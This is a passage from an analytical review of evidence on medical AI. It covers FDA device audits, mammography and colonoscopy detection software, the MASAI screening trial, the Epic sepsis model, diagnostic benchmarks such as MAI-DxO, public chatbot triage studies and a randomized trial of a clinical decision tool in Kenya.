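Three teams have searched public documents for evidence on these later steps. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) reviews the FDA's summaries for 717 radiology devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers 903 devices from all specialties. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov for trials that could be linked to an authorized device.

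| Devices searched | Evidence found | Number of devices |
|---|---|---|
| 717 in radiology, to June 2024 | Clinical testing | 208 (29%) |
| | Testing with a person using the device | 56 (8%) |
| | Prospective testing | 33 (5%) |
| 903 in all specialties, to August 2024 | A clinical performance study | 505 (56%) |
| | A study described as prospective or randomized | 53 (6%) |
| 1,357 in all specialties, to December 2025 | A linked, registered trial | 34 (2.5%) |
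| | A trial whose main measure was a patient-centred outcome | 3 (0.2%) |

In a *prospective* study, researchers fix the plan before they collect cases, instead of taking old scans from an archive. This makes it harder to choose convenient cases, but it doesn't mean that anyone followed the patients' health. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a prospective trial of software that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist. The researchers enrolled 900 people, but the results were sensitivity (87.2%) and specificity (90.7%), the same measures that a study of archived images would give.

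Abulibdeh and colleagues counted an outcome as patient-centred if it concerned survival, serious illness, hospital readmission, quality of life or the ability to function. Of the 34 trials, 28 used accuracy or another stand-in for health as their main measure, and three used workflow. The remaining three tested for a benefit to patients, but the count doesn't show whether they found one.

Clinical studies seem to be twice as common in Windecker's sample as in Sivakumar's, and the mix of specialties can't explain the difference. Windecker's sample had 505 devices with a reported clinical study. Even if those included all 211 devices outside radiology, the other 294 would be radiology devices, or 42% of the 692 in the sample. The two teams must have counted different things as clinical studies. The summaries are often vague enough to allow this, since 259 of the 505 devices had summaries that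 didn't give the study's design.

The registry figure is probably a large undercount of prospective studies. Sivakumar and colleagues found prospective testing for 33 radiology devices in the FDA's own summaries, while Abulibdeh and colleagues, whose list covers about a year and a half more, found registered trials for only three. They took the registration numbers from FDA summaries, so they would miss any prospective study that a company didn't register or whose registration it didn't mention. Companies also write these summaries before clearance, so the summaries can't include later trials. A smaller error runs in the other direction, because the article describes the 34 trials as prospective but its own table classes four of them as retrospective.

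So when the public record doesn't mention a study, that is weak evidence that nobody did one, and even weaker evidence that the product doesn't work. Windecker and colleagues separate the 218 devices whose summaries state that the company did no clinical study from the 180 whose summaries don't say either way. Only the first group clearly lacked a clinical study at the time of authorization, and some of those devices may not have needed one. Software that removes noise from a scan, for example, wouldn't be expected to go through a mortality trial.

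A fairer denominator would include only products that flag, detect or diagnose disease. These made up about 29% of the devices classified by Singh and colleagues. At that share, they would number roughly 400 of the 1,357. Even if all three patient-centred trials tested products of this kind, they would cover less than 1% of them.

Abulibdeh and colleagues also had no comparison group of devices without AI, and they acknowledge that their figures can't show whether AI devices are worse than the rest of the market. The audits do show that a hospital choosing between two products will rarely find public evidence that either improves patients' health, and will often struggle to find evidence that either improves the work of the doctors who use it. Sivakumar and colleagues cite research on chest X-rays in which weaker radiologists did not necessarily get better with AI assistance, so the software's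 own accuracy is a poor substitute for evidence of how it affects doctors' work.

### The first mammography software

One kind of product, *computer-aided detection* for mammograms (breast X-rays), has a record of almost thirty years. The FDA approved it in 1998. The software marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist decided whether each one needed a closer look.

Computer-aided detection had done well on test sets. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes one test in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them from women whose cancer had been found only after a negative screening. With the software, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%. They also wanted to call back more of the healthy women, 23.9% instead of 16.9%. In a screening clinic with five cancers per 1,000 women, the same changes would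 mean half an extra cancer found and about 70 extra women called back per 1,000 screened. The trade looks more tolerable in the test set because a quarter of the cases there are cancers. Those cancers were unusually hard to detect, though, so the trade in practice may not have been as bad.

American clinics adopted the software after insurers began to pay more for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used it for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. The timing suggests that payment drove adoption, though digital mammography was spreading in the same years and made the software easier to run. Using the software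 cost more than $400 million a year.

The early results from ordinary practice were poor. Seven of 43 mammography facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado introduced the software between 1998 and 2002:

| At the seven facilities | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

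The fall in specificity and the rise in biopsies were statistically significant, but the rise in sensitivity was not. Only 156 women in the "after" column had cancer, too few to rule out a real gain in sensitivity. The figures do show that many more healthy women went through further tests.

A longer follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, summarised in NEJM Clinician, found a similar but smaller effect. Specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% at the centres that adopted the software, and sensitivity did not change. The harm in the first years may have been partly due to inexperience, or to which seven facilities happened to adopt early.

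Lehman and colleagues then examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when the software was no longer new. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software (95% confidence interval 83.6% to 86.9%) and 87.3% without it (84.5% to 89.7%). Specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

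More worryingly, among the 107 radiologists in Lehman and colleagues' study who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis. These radiologists also used the software for most of their mammograms (a median of 93%), and the ones they read without it weren't chosen at random. The result is therefore a reason to suspect harm but doesn't establish it.

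### Why a gain on the test set disappeared

Part of the explanation is that false marks outnumber true ones by far more in screening practice than in testing. In the test with 19 radiologists, the software placed 340 marks, and about one in 20 pointed to a cancer. In screening practice, radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for each one on a cancer. Radiologists who take every mark seriously will call back far too many women, but if they learn to dismiss the marks, they will eventually dismiss one that points to a cancer.

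Radiologists may also relax when the software marks nothing. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately filled the set with AI errors, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to normal practice. But a fall is consistent with readers treating an unmarked image as cleared, a mistake the FDA warned hospitals about with stroke software.

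Wrong suggestions can also mislead readers. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside what they believed was AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The advice was fake, and it was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a product in clinical use would be. Ordinary accuracy tests can't detect either effect because they don't involve readers.

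### The Swedish trial

The best evidence for newer mammography software comes from a randomized trial called MASAI, with almost 106,000 women in Sweden's screening programme. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram there. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram's risk, sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez summarises:

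| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The mammogram-reading workload fell by 44%, and no more women were called back for false alarms than before. A programme short of radiologists would therefore have good reason to adopt the system on these results alone.

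*Interval cancers*, the trial's main outcome, are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due (or within two years of a woman's last screening). They matter because screening failed to catch them in time. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI system *non-inferior* if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it passed fairly narrowly. The trial makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it doesn't show that they fell.

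With about 53,000 women in each group, these rates mean that radiologists found roughly 340 cancers at screening with AI and 265 without it, a difference of about 75. But there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 against 93. Even at the most favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would be about 33. So most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced before the next screening. Some would have been found at that screening or later, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them did harm, a problem known as *overdiagnosis*.

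The gain in sensitivity doesn't settle which it was. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers, so it rises when screening finds more cancers of any kind, including harmless ones. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to about 78%.

Gommers and colleagues counted fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 against 89) and fewer large or otherwise advanced ones (38 against 48), though they present these as descriptive comparisons, not tests. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the additional cancers found at screening were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That may be right, but slow-growing cancers can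 look the same. Following the same women through later screening rounds would be more informative, because if the AI had found cancers early, the women in that group should have fewer of them later. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an outcome.

### What changed between 1998 and MASAI

The obvious difference is the software. The Swedish programme used Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as a convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns from images which features matter. The old software produced many false marks, so Transpara's better ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue is probably an important part of the explanation.

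But the American and Swedish studies differed in many other ways too. In the American clinics, the software added marks to a radiologist's existing work. The Swedish programme used the software to set how many radiologists read each mammogram, which moved their attention towards the women most likely to have cancer. Swedish radiologists also call back far fewer women. In an interim analysis of MASAI, the rate was about 2% in both groups, compared with 8% to 13% in the American studies. The Swedish trial assigned women at random, whereas the American studies compared clinics and radiologists that had chosen whether to use the software.

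An older trial suggests that how clinics use the software matters a good deal. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomized comparison with double reading, concluded that one radiologist with the old type of software could be an alternative to two without it. The technology had disappointed when added to American practice, but it looked respectable as a replacement for a second reader.

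For the same reason, an American hospital can't assume the Swedish result applies to it. If one radiologist reads each mammogram, there is no second reading to eliminate, and MASAI did not compare a single radiologist with and without AI. Non-randomized screening studies elsewhere have found 17% and 18% more cancers with AI. These gains are smaller than MASAI's 29%, but they support the claim that AI improves detection.

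Transpara also shows how hard it is to connect a trial with an entry on the FDA's list. Its maker claimed equivalence to a wrist-fracture detector. MASAI, one of the largest trials of any medical AI, tested software from the Transpara family, but the abstract of its final report refers to the software only as "AI", so someone searching the literature by product name could miss it. An FDA summary written before the trial ended could not include these results either.

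Good results on old images don't guarantee good results on new ones, either. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluates Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 archived mammograms, the system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read them. Both figures are low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared late. The team then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new cases differed enough from the archived ones that the team had to recalibrate the planned cut-off.

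### Finding polyps, with and without help

Colonoscopy provides a second test of whether accuracy predicts benefit to patients. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. AI software analyzes the video and marks possible polyps on the screen.

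Sánchez summarises two randomized trials. Repici and colleagues found that the software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 patients. Wang and colleagues found a rise from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058 patients. These are big improvements in a rate that doctors already treat as a marker of good practice. The label is also reliable, because a laboratory can examine the removed tissue and confirm that it is an adenoma.

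In the trial by Repici and colleagues, however, the gain was mostly in small adenomas. Doctors using the software found adenomas of 5 millimetres or less in 33.7% of patients, compared with 26.5% without it, and adenomas of 6 to 9 millimetres in 10.6%, compared with 5.8%. Many small adenomas never become cancer, so finding more of them may not reduce cancers by the same proportion. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed bowel cancer or died of it.

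The software may also affect how doctors work when it is switched off. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it into routine practice. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

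This may be an early sign that AI makes doctors lose their skills, but people often cite it as proof. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, and other explanations are possible. Once a centre has the software, doctors may examine a different sort of patient without it. The researchers adjusted for some differences and the association remained, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Doctors might also pay less attention without the prompts, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Sánchez found no other direct study of this kind.

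If the effect is real, its importance depends on how often doctors work without the software. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 9 to 14 percentage points when it is on, as in the two trials, and having used it lowers doctors' detection rate by 6 points when it is off. A centre would then find fewer adenomas overall if it used the software in less than about 30% to 40% of its colonoscopies. This estimate is rough because it combines results from very different hospitals, but it suggests that occasional use could be worse than either constant use or none.

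A loss of skill would also distort the trials. If the same doctors perform colonoscopies in both groups, and regular exposure to AI makes them worse without it, the control group will do worse than it would have before the software was introduced. Part of the software's measured benefit would then only offset the skill that doctors had lost by using it. Comparing the control group with the same doctors' results from before they used AI would help to reveal this.

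### Recalls and reports of harm

Evidence of harm can also emerge after a product is on sale. Windecker and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices (4.8%), at a median of 1.2 years after authorization. Only 30% of the recalled devices had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of the others, but this difference does not establish that testing prevents recalls.

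Hardware is a likely confounder. Manufacturers had recalled 29 of the 239 devices that combined software with equipment (12%), and 14 of the 664 that were software alone (2%). Equipment has more parts that can fail, and its makers may have less reason to run a clinical study of the AI inside it. The published figures don't separate the effect of hardware from the effect of lacking a clinical study.

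Devices are also often recalled for reasons other than the AI's judgment. Manufacturers recalled some AI-enabled scanners because lubricating grease left marks on head images, and another device because of its battery life. But one recall was for low sensitivity, which had delayed diagnosis and treatment.

The FDA has received few reports of harm from AI devices. In November 2024, its adverse-event database held 489 reports on the 691 AI devices it had authorized by July 2023: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Only 36 of the devices had any reports. A report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm, and a lack of reports is even weaker evidence that a device is safe. If software fails to flag a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the patient may not learn of the cancer until two years later, and nobody may think to blame the software.

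Clinicians can't easily notice such failures because they see the results one patient at a time. Sánchez cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that hundreds of American hospitals had installed before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Staff had been using it routinely without recognising how badly it performed, so a database that relies on people reporting problems they notice would have had little to record.

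### From a faster alert to a better recovery

Researchers have measured one step that the clearance study for stroke software left out. In the ContaCT study, the program alerted a specialist about 51 minutes sooner than usual care did. Sánchez describes a later randomized trial at four specialised stroke centres, which combined this type of software with group messaging for the stroke team. The centres switched the system on at different times, in random order, so researchers could compare each centre before and after the switch, and also with the other centres. Among 243 patients who had a blocked artery reopened, treatment began about 11 minutes sooner with the system.

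The two figures come from different hospitals, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, it makes sense that most of the time saved on an alert would not carry through to treatment. The team has to assemble, examine the patient and prepare the room, and at a specialised centre someone may already be looking at the scan when the alert arrives. Saving 11 minutes is worthwhile in a stroke, but the trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better. The claim that they do still depends on separate research about the harm caused by delay, as it did when the FDA authorized ContaCT.

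Across these uses, randomized trials support the claim that good software leads to more cancers and adenomas being found, or to earlier treatment. The closest any trial came to measuring health itself was MASAI's interval cancer result, which was no worse with AI than with a second radiologist. Whether the software reduces deaths from breast or bowel cancer, or reduces disability after a stroke, remains untested.

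Few trials measure whether these tools benefit patients, partly because such trials must be very large. Breast cancer is rare enough among screened women that a study of the old detection software would have needed about 750,000 mammograms to reliably measure its effect on radiologists' accuracy, and a trial measuring deaths would take even longer. A company that updates its software every year has little incentive to start one. More accurate labels would not make such a trial smaller. Pathologists can confirm nearly every cancer and adenoma in these studies, but their reports don't show which patients benefited from a computer's help in finding one.

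## Trials and field studies of open-ended medical advice

The FDA has authorized almost no AI that gives medical advice, but researchers have often tested these tools anyway. Whether the tools help patients is still mostly an open question. People often mistake a lack of authorization for a lack of testing, or even for evidence that a tool doesn't help. Several research teams have run randomized studies of advice tools that never went through FDA review, and one team followed more than 9,000 patients to see whether they got better. Very few of the authorized imaging devices have comparable evidence.

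### A sepsis alarm that spread before outsiders tested it

The Epic Sepsis Model is a warning system that missed two thirds of sepsis cases in a 2021 evaluation. It makes a narrow prediction and gives no open-ended advice, but it shows that a product can be studied extensively without being authorized. Epic, which sells hospital record software, released the model in 2018. Hospitals adopted it without FDA review, although the agency's current guidance treats a sepsis alarm as a medical device.

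Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests in which the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the poor results, including that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so some of the model's apparent predictive ability came from the doctor's judgment.

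Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. For each version they set the cut-off that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Range across the four systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

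The new version did better at every site, but roughly three quarters or more of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The 60% sensitivity figure also leaves out some early cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis by then. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. Counting those as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

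The definition of sepsis used to score the model is also a problem. Wong and colleagues used the standard Sepsis-3 definition and counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if doctors had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If the model flagged an infection that every doctor missed, the alert would count as a false alarm. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic also trained version 2 on Sepsis-3, so part of its lead over version 1 may come from being trained on the same definition used to score it.

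Outside testing may have helped produce a better model, but the old one stayed in use. In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, by Epic's count, and more than 100 organizations were still using version 1.

Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives. The nearest evidence is a study by Nahass and colleagues of a broader AI alert that automatically called out a hospital's rapid response team. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises the study, which found that fewer inpatients died with the system in place. The result is promising, but it is only an association, and other changes in care could have contributed.

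### Hard cases with a known diagnosis

MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, comes much closer to a consultation. It starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A single language model simulates a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one tracks the cost, and one checks the others' work.

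*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft test of AI diagnosis that uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, is given each case file and reveals a finding only when the doctor or AI being tested asks for it. If they order a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic.

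A third model, the judge, compares the final answer with the published diagnosis and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same as for the published diagnosis. Microsoft's physicians disagreed with the judge on 5 of the 112 diagnoses they checked, and thought it was too strict in four of those.

With this design, the software can work through the case in any way, and the tester can still score a definite final answer without judging whether each question was the best one to ask.

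The latest results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO got 83% of the journal cases right, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that doctors without references scored only 22% on the journal cases. Textbooks and internet search raised the doctors' score by about 14 percentage points, so their gap with MAI-DxO depends a good deal on what they may use.

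The comparison also depends on which doctors take part. Hospitals usually send patients like those in the journal to specialists or teams, but Microsoft's comparison included neither. 박 attributes this objection to the news site TechCrunch. The emergency result is probably more informative because generalists are a more natural comparison there.

The models were fairly recent. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 worked best inside the system. It attributes much of the improvement to the models, with Microsoft's panel adding to it. Today's models would probably do at least as well.

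The journal score should be discounted a little for two reasons. First, the cases are published, so the answers may be in a model's training data. Nori and colleagues held back 56 cases from 2024 and 2025 partly to check for this, but newer models may have been trained on those too. Second, every case ends in a diagnosis worth publishing. A system that never judged a patient healthy would do well, and the score wouldn't measure how often it recommends biopsies for healthy people.

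The final diagnosis is also the easiest part of the process to score, and may be the part models do best. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study by Rao and colleagues in which models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider before reaching it. Scoring only the final diagnosis can hide this weakness, because a doctor who never thought of a heart attack would still be right about a patient whose tight chest turned out to be a strained muscle.

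Other researchers have scored more of the process. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, collects eight comparisons of doctors and AI, including these five:

| Task | AI tested | Doctors alone | Doctors using the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six written cases | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Ten likeliest diagnoses, 302 journal cases | PaLM 2, fine-tuned | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
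| Deciding what to do next, five written cases | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Second opinion on 76 real emergency cases | o1 | 55.3% | Not tested | 67.1% |
| Treatment plan at the first of several visits, 100 scenarios with actors | Gemini 1.5 Flash, fine-tuned | 72% | Not tested | 95% |

Scoring differs between rows, so results can't be compared across them. The AI did better in every row, sometimes by a lot, and all the models are old.

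The results for doctors using the AI are less encouraging. In the six-case study, doctors gained two points from a tool that scored 18 points higher than they did. They either didn't ask it the right questions or didn't believe its answers. These studies can't show how a patient would fare with the same tool, and neither can Microsoft's. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

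The same hospital supplied the 76 emergency cases in the table. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one in which the model correctly linked a patient's heart inflammation to a history of lupus. The model worked from the written record after the event, so someone had already questioned the patient and recorded the answers.

### When the public does the asking

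In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested language models with users who had no medical training. They randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to get help from one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant read a scenario, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the patient. Participants then chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant.

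Three doctors set the correct level of care by revising the ten scenarios until they all agreed on it. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. This gave the study a firm answer key for urgency advice, but only by removing any case on which careful doctors would disagree. The chest-pain example, in which the person leaves out their age and medical history, would have needed a rewrite to be included.

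The models did well on conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenario. Much of that performance disappeared once a participant was involved:

| Who identified at least one relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Model during its conversation with a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| Participant, after the conversation | Under 34.5% |

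The conversations went wrong in two ways. First, the model sometimes didn't get the information it needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description, and participants added more later in only seven of those. Second, the model sometimes named a relevant condition that the participant didn't adopt. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were not very good at identifying the correct ones.

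The models alone matched the doctors' judgment of urgency in 56.3% of cases. Participants using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. Participants in every group tended to underestimate the urgency. In one example, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. A model's response to one recommended emergency care, while its response to the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

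Bean's study found chatbots worse than searching the web only for naming conditions, though people sometimes cite it as proof that they are worse in general. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of finding a relevant condition, but there was no significant difference in deciding how urgently to get help, which matters more for safety. In UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, who runs a diagnostic safety programme, reviews this study and other recent work and advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage at this time. His caution is reasonable, but most of the control group also chose the wrong level of care, so Bean's results give little reason to expect that searching the web would be safer.

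By contrast, in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through written cases, and those with a language model picked the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% without one. Medical students know which details matter and can recognise a sensible suggestion, which fits Bean's account of where the public went wrong. The cases were also unusually hard, including one that nobody in the control group solved.

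Bean's study tested chatbots between August and October 2024, using models that are now several generations old. Current models would almost certainly score higher when given the full scenario. They may also be better at asking for missing details, which would reduce the first loss. It's less clear that a better model would fix the second, because that depends on what people do with a list of possibilities. Participants reached the models through a research website, so the study didn't test any company's consumer health product. The figure of about a third shouldn't be quoted as the success rate of a chatbot in late 2026, but a company that says its product does better should show it with real users.

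Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they had difficulty with different scenarios than real people did. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. The MAI-DxO test has a similar weakness because its gatekeeper answers every clear question accurately and in clinical language, while a real patient may forget a relevant detail, such as a trip to Argentina.

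### Two studies at clinics in Kenya

The best evidence from routine care comes from Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model in the background to check the clinician's notes at key points in the visit, and interrupts only if it detects a possible mistake.

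*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians rated the care from visit records, and by their ratings, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, which supplied the model, was a partner in the study. The result was encouraging, but physicians can judge only whether the care looked right when they work from records.

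Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomized trial to test whether patients got better, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. They enrolled 9,691 patients and asked experts to decide, 14 days after each visit, whether the treatment had failed. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes this as one of the first randomized trials of whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

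| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Died or went into hospital | 14 | 17 |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers' main analysis found 23% lower odds of failure (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinicians, not patients, and the clinics ended up unbalanced. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than others, the raw comparison is misleading. Still, the change in direction after adjustment is a reason for some caution, and the interval includes the possibility of no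 effect.

The best estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the trial was too small to tell whether that is right. If it is, each failure avoided would cost about $8 in model fees, since the language model cost four cents per patient. Most of the patients had infections or fevers, and only 2% did badly whatever the clinician did, which left little room for improvement.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the AI group higher on diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes, with the odds of a better rating around 70% higher for each. But the study found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the care of high blood pressure and malnutrition, perhaps because there were too few such cases. Clinicians may also have written fuller notes because they knew the software would read them, in which case part of the gain reflects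 better notes rather than better care.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the serious alerts. It rated 91.8% of them as at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the visits with these alerts, followed it partly in 57.3%, and ignored it in the rest. The panel considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

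The tool in the trial ran on GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026), and a current model would no doubt catch more mistakes. But the advice was already good in most of the alerts the panel reviewed, and clinicians often didn't act on it. A better model may not change their response much. Changing when the alert appears, or how the advice is explained, might do more.

### What hasn't been tested much

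These studies cover much of open-ended care: working out a diagnosis step by step, choosing the next test, judging urgency from a clear description, and checking a clinician's plan. They mostly cover single encounters. The scenarios in the actor study ran over several visits, but the patients weren't ill, so they couldn't get better or worse. The Kenyan trial followed real patients for only 14 days, which is long enough for a chest infection but much too short for high blood pressure.

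There is even less evidence about long conversations. MAI-DxO stops when it names a disease, and Bean's participants had no reason to come back the next day. A worried person might return to a chatbot every evening for a month, adding or dropping symptoms each time. None of these researchers looked at whether the advice stays consistent or drifts towards what the person wants to hear.

Reassurance is a large part of ordinary medicine, and it is hard to score. When a doctor correctly tells someone that they can stay at home, they sleep, avoid an unnecessary trip to hospital and still know which symptoms should bring them back. Researchers could measure all of these benefits. In the Kenyan trial, researchers found no difference in patient satisfaction between the groups, but they couldn't tell from satisfaction whether anyone had been wrongly reassured.

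Rare, severe errors are even harder to measure because studies need so many patients to detect them. An independent review linked none of the deaths or hospital stays in the Kenyan trial to the software. But when no such events occur among *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. With 4,693 patients in the AI group, the trial is compatible with as many as about 640 serious harms per million visits, even with a clinician checking every suggestion.

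Rare benefits are just as hard to measure. Michigan Public describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. Catching it may have mattered more than improving dozens of notes, but one case would barely change a 14-day failure rate.

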